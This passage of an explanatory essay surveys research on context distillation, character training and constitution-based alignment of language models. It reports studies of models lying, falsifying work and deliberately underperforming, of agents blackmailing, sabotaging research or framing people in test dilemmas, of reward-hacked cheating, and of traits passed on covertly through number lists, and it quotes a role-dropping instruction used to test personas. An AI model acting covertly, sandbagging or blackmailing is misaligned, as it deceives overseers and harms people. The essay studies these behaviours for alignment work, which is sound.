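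*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* tested whether deliberative alignment could stop o3 and o4-mini from acting covertly, such as by lying, falsifying work or deliberately underperforming. The models were trained on synthetic agent tasks with conflicting rules, then tested on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert behavior fell sharply but did not disappear, and part of the drop probably came from the models' awareness of their situation. Hidden goals could persist after the training, and later training for capabilities undid some of the benefit.

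This erosion matters to the dispute about whether alignment keeps pace with capabilities, because further training weakened values that were already in the weights. The result does not show what happens when a model gains skills through its context, because the weights then stay the same.

### Characters that outlast an instruction to drop them

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) distilled written constitutions into assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The 11 resulting characters included sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity.

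The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answered the same requests without it. The researchers did not train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Its main loss for each pair is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

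Here y₊ is the teacher's answer, y₋ is the student's original answer, π₀ is the student before training and π is the student during it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a number into a probability, and β was 0.1. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 5 and lowers that of the student's original answer by 5, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Half of that change comes from making the original answer less likely, so a student can reach a low loss without matching its prompted teacher.

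In a second stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on them.

To test whether the characters would persist, the researchers added instructions to 500 requests. One instruction told the model to "ignore any notions of role-play" and respond as its real identity. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. Models given a character through a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. Activation steering preserved the characters much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The fully trained models kept their characters best on average.

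This is good evidence that training changed the models' default behavior, but weaker evidence that they resist pressure. A model with a sarcastic system prompt can obey the instruction by dropping the sarcasm, but a model trained to be sarcastic may respond that way naturally, so it can obey while staying sarcastic. A better test of values would be to ask both models to do something the constitution forbids.

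The context could still make a trained character respond more like the ordinary assistant. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score for identifying the character in the second answer, where 1 means perfect classification.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
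|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The distilled models sometimes lost their characters after a single ordinary answer in the context. Training on self-written text prevented most of this, perhaps because that text included long conversations, whereas distillation had used single answers.

Maiya and colleagues also found that the models became less inclined to show traits opposed to their constitutions, although the constitutions described only desired behavior. They take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the text. But the teacher's answers probably lacked those traits too, so the models could have learned this by imitation. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' preferences among traits much more similar, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87, but all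 three had learned from the same teacher, which also judged this test.

They report little loss of general ability except in the malicious character. But a model can adopt the manner of an honest character and still answer fewer questions truthfully. The flourishing constitution describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths, yet Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent with it.

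### A constitution as a prompt and as a document

Besides distilling a statement of values, a developer can train a model on documents about those values to teach it what the statement contains. Anthropic does both. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses the constitution to create training data. This data includes material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses. The constitution gives reasons for most of its principles because Anthropic expects this to help models apply them in new situations.

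In *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts how an earlier text describing Claude's values became public. Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the long text, which was not in its system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Ordinary context distillation would not explain how Claude could recite the text, because a student model could learn a prompt's wording only from answers that quoted it.

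In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Safe responses to similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Safe responses written with extra instructions, later removed | 3% |
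| The same method with about three times as much text | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 1% |

Every response in the second and third rows avoided the misaligned action. The more effective data differed because Claude wrote the responses under a system prompt that led it to discuss its ethics and values more often. The prompt therefore mainly contributed the reasoning that accompanied the action. The 3 percent figure comes from the best of several prompts, so it may slightly overstate the effect.

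The advice data worked with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. Claude drafted each response under a prompt encouraging it to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in context. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training, so most of the improvement came from rewriting with the relevant section in context.

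The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Training on a prompted model's answers can suppress a behavior in familiar situations without teaching the model to apply the underlying value in unfamiliar ones.

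In the document approach, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents did not target such dilemmas. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than questions and answers containing the same information. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike some of the benefit in o3 and o4-mini.

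OpenAI's early experiments were less encouraging, since midtraining on aligned documents made little difference on realistic tests. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ. Neither result shows whether a model learns the same values from a constitution in its context.

### The prompt as a record of the weight change

Another reason to prefer context distillation, proposed on an AI safety forum in 2026, is that the prompt is a readable record of what training changed. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes an automatic grader, including cheating, and provides no description of the resulting weight change. A developer could instead search for advice that raises the model's score when placed in the context, read it, edit or reject it, and distill only the advice they accept. An automated search could produce thousands of these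 texts, each corresponding to one update.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, distills hints describing the desired behavior into its model Composer 2.5.

A text can be readable without explaining much. One example in the forum argument is a contest, set by the mathematician Terence Tao, to write advice that helps a language model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. The leading entry is a list of rules to apply in order. Some follow from algebra, but others require the answer "false" whenever certain counts of variables occur, with no reason given. Few readers could tell from the text when these rules will fail.

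The effect of a text also depends on the model. Ichihara and colleagues improved a student's mathematics by giving its teacher an algebra example with a wrong answer, although someone who read only the example would have expected the student to get worse. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, a prompt about quantum mechanics made a specially trained model talk about conquering humanity. Developers therefore have to test the student to find out what it learned, even though they know what text they put into the teacher's context.

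### Number lists that carry a trait

Subliminal learning is a harder test of the argument because the trait does not appear in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. They prompted a teacher model with a trait, for example "You are obsessed with cats", and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait, and answered a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

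A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the prompt shifts a model's activations by v = (1, 1). The numbers it writes depend on the activations through u = (1, 0.5), and its enthusiasm for cats depends on them through w = (0, 1). The prompt therefore changes the numbers by u·v = 1.5 and the enthusiasm by w·v = 1. If gradient descent adjusts the student's own shift, starting from zero, until its numbers match, it arrives at

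s = (u·v / |u|²) u = (1.2, 0.6)

The student's numbers now change by 1.5, as they should, and its enthusiasm for cats rises by 0.6. Training never involved cats, but the student gained 60 percent of the teacher's enthusiasm because numbers and cats depend partly on the same activations. In a different model, the two might depend on unrelated activations, and the trait would not carry over. This fits how Maiya and colleagues describe the effect, as occurring between models from the same pre-trained checkpoint. They had this effect in mind when they trained their students on self-written text.

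Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also observed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Others later found it in Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training LoRA adapters instead of the full weights. If that is correct, the risk depends on how a developer trains the student.

Subliminal learning partly supports the forum argument. A developer who inspected the training data would find only numbers, so a filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing. The teacher's prompt is the better record because it states the trait. When the teacher and student start from the same weights, the prompt is the only difference between them, so anything new the student learns from the teacher must come from the prompt's effect.

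The prompt is a less complete record of what the student may learn when the teacher has other traits. If a developer had earlier fine-tuned the teacher on bad advice, the student could pick up traits from that training too, and the prompt would not show them. The prompt also leaves out traits that come with the character it describes. A model told to love cats may become more playful, and the student might learn that from the number lists too.

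These experiments also provide some evidence about mechanism. The student trained only on number lists, without the prompt, yet it came to resemble the prompted teacher on a different subject. This would be surprising if training had reproduced the teacher's numbers through an unrelated computation. It suggests that the prompt and the training sometimes change activations used both to generate numbers and to respond on the other subject. However, the evidence covers only simple traits, and the student did not always acquire them.

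### Several kinds of training in one assistant

Deployed assistants provide less evidence about mechanism than this artificial experiment, because their developers do not try to reproduce the prompted model exactly. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all filtered the prompted teacher's answers before training the student on them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes safety training as automatically printing safety prompts into the weights, which would be a fair description if the student trained on everything the teacher wrote.

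Filtering can greatly change the behavior a student is trained to reproduce. Suppose a prompted model handles 60 percent of harmful requests well, and a filter keeps 95 percent of its good answers and 20 percent of its bad ones. Good answers then make up 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08), or 88 percent, of the training data. A student that learned this data perfectly would behave well 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the prompted model. Filtering would therefore make the student safer but a less accurate copy of the prompted model.

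Reinforcement learning changes the model again by rewarding answers that the prompted teacher and the student may both have given rarely, so the finished assistant's scores reflect the combined effect of all the stages. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examined one stage, supervised fine-tuning. Pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were given only this further training scored much like the production models on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers and cheating. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models.

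The finding suggests that reinforcement learning adds little to these properties in Gemini. It doesn't show how much written principles contribute, because supervised fine-tuning can use examples written by people, outputs from a prompted model, or both. A reader asked the researchers whether distilling a system prompt would count as supervised fine-tuning in their experiment. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether Gemini's safety comes from context distillation.

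The term "distillation" is also used more broadly now. According to Hugging Face, many developers train separate experts in mathematics, programming and other areas with reinforcement learning, then distill them into one model. These experts have different weights from the student, so the method's success does not show whether a prompt works like training.

Different kinds of training can also produce different mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning and a preference-based method in three open models. They found that the training method, as well as the safety data, determined how the models computed refusals. A prompted refusal might therefore resemble one kind of trained refusal and not another.

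A company could get clearer evidence by saving a copy of its model after each stage. It would distill a policy without filtering, then add filtering and reinforcement learning separately. It would then compare each copy with the original model prompted with the policy. The comparison would have to cover activations and unfamiliar requests as well as safety scores.
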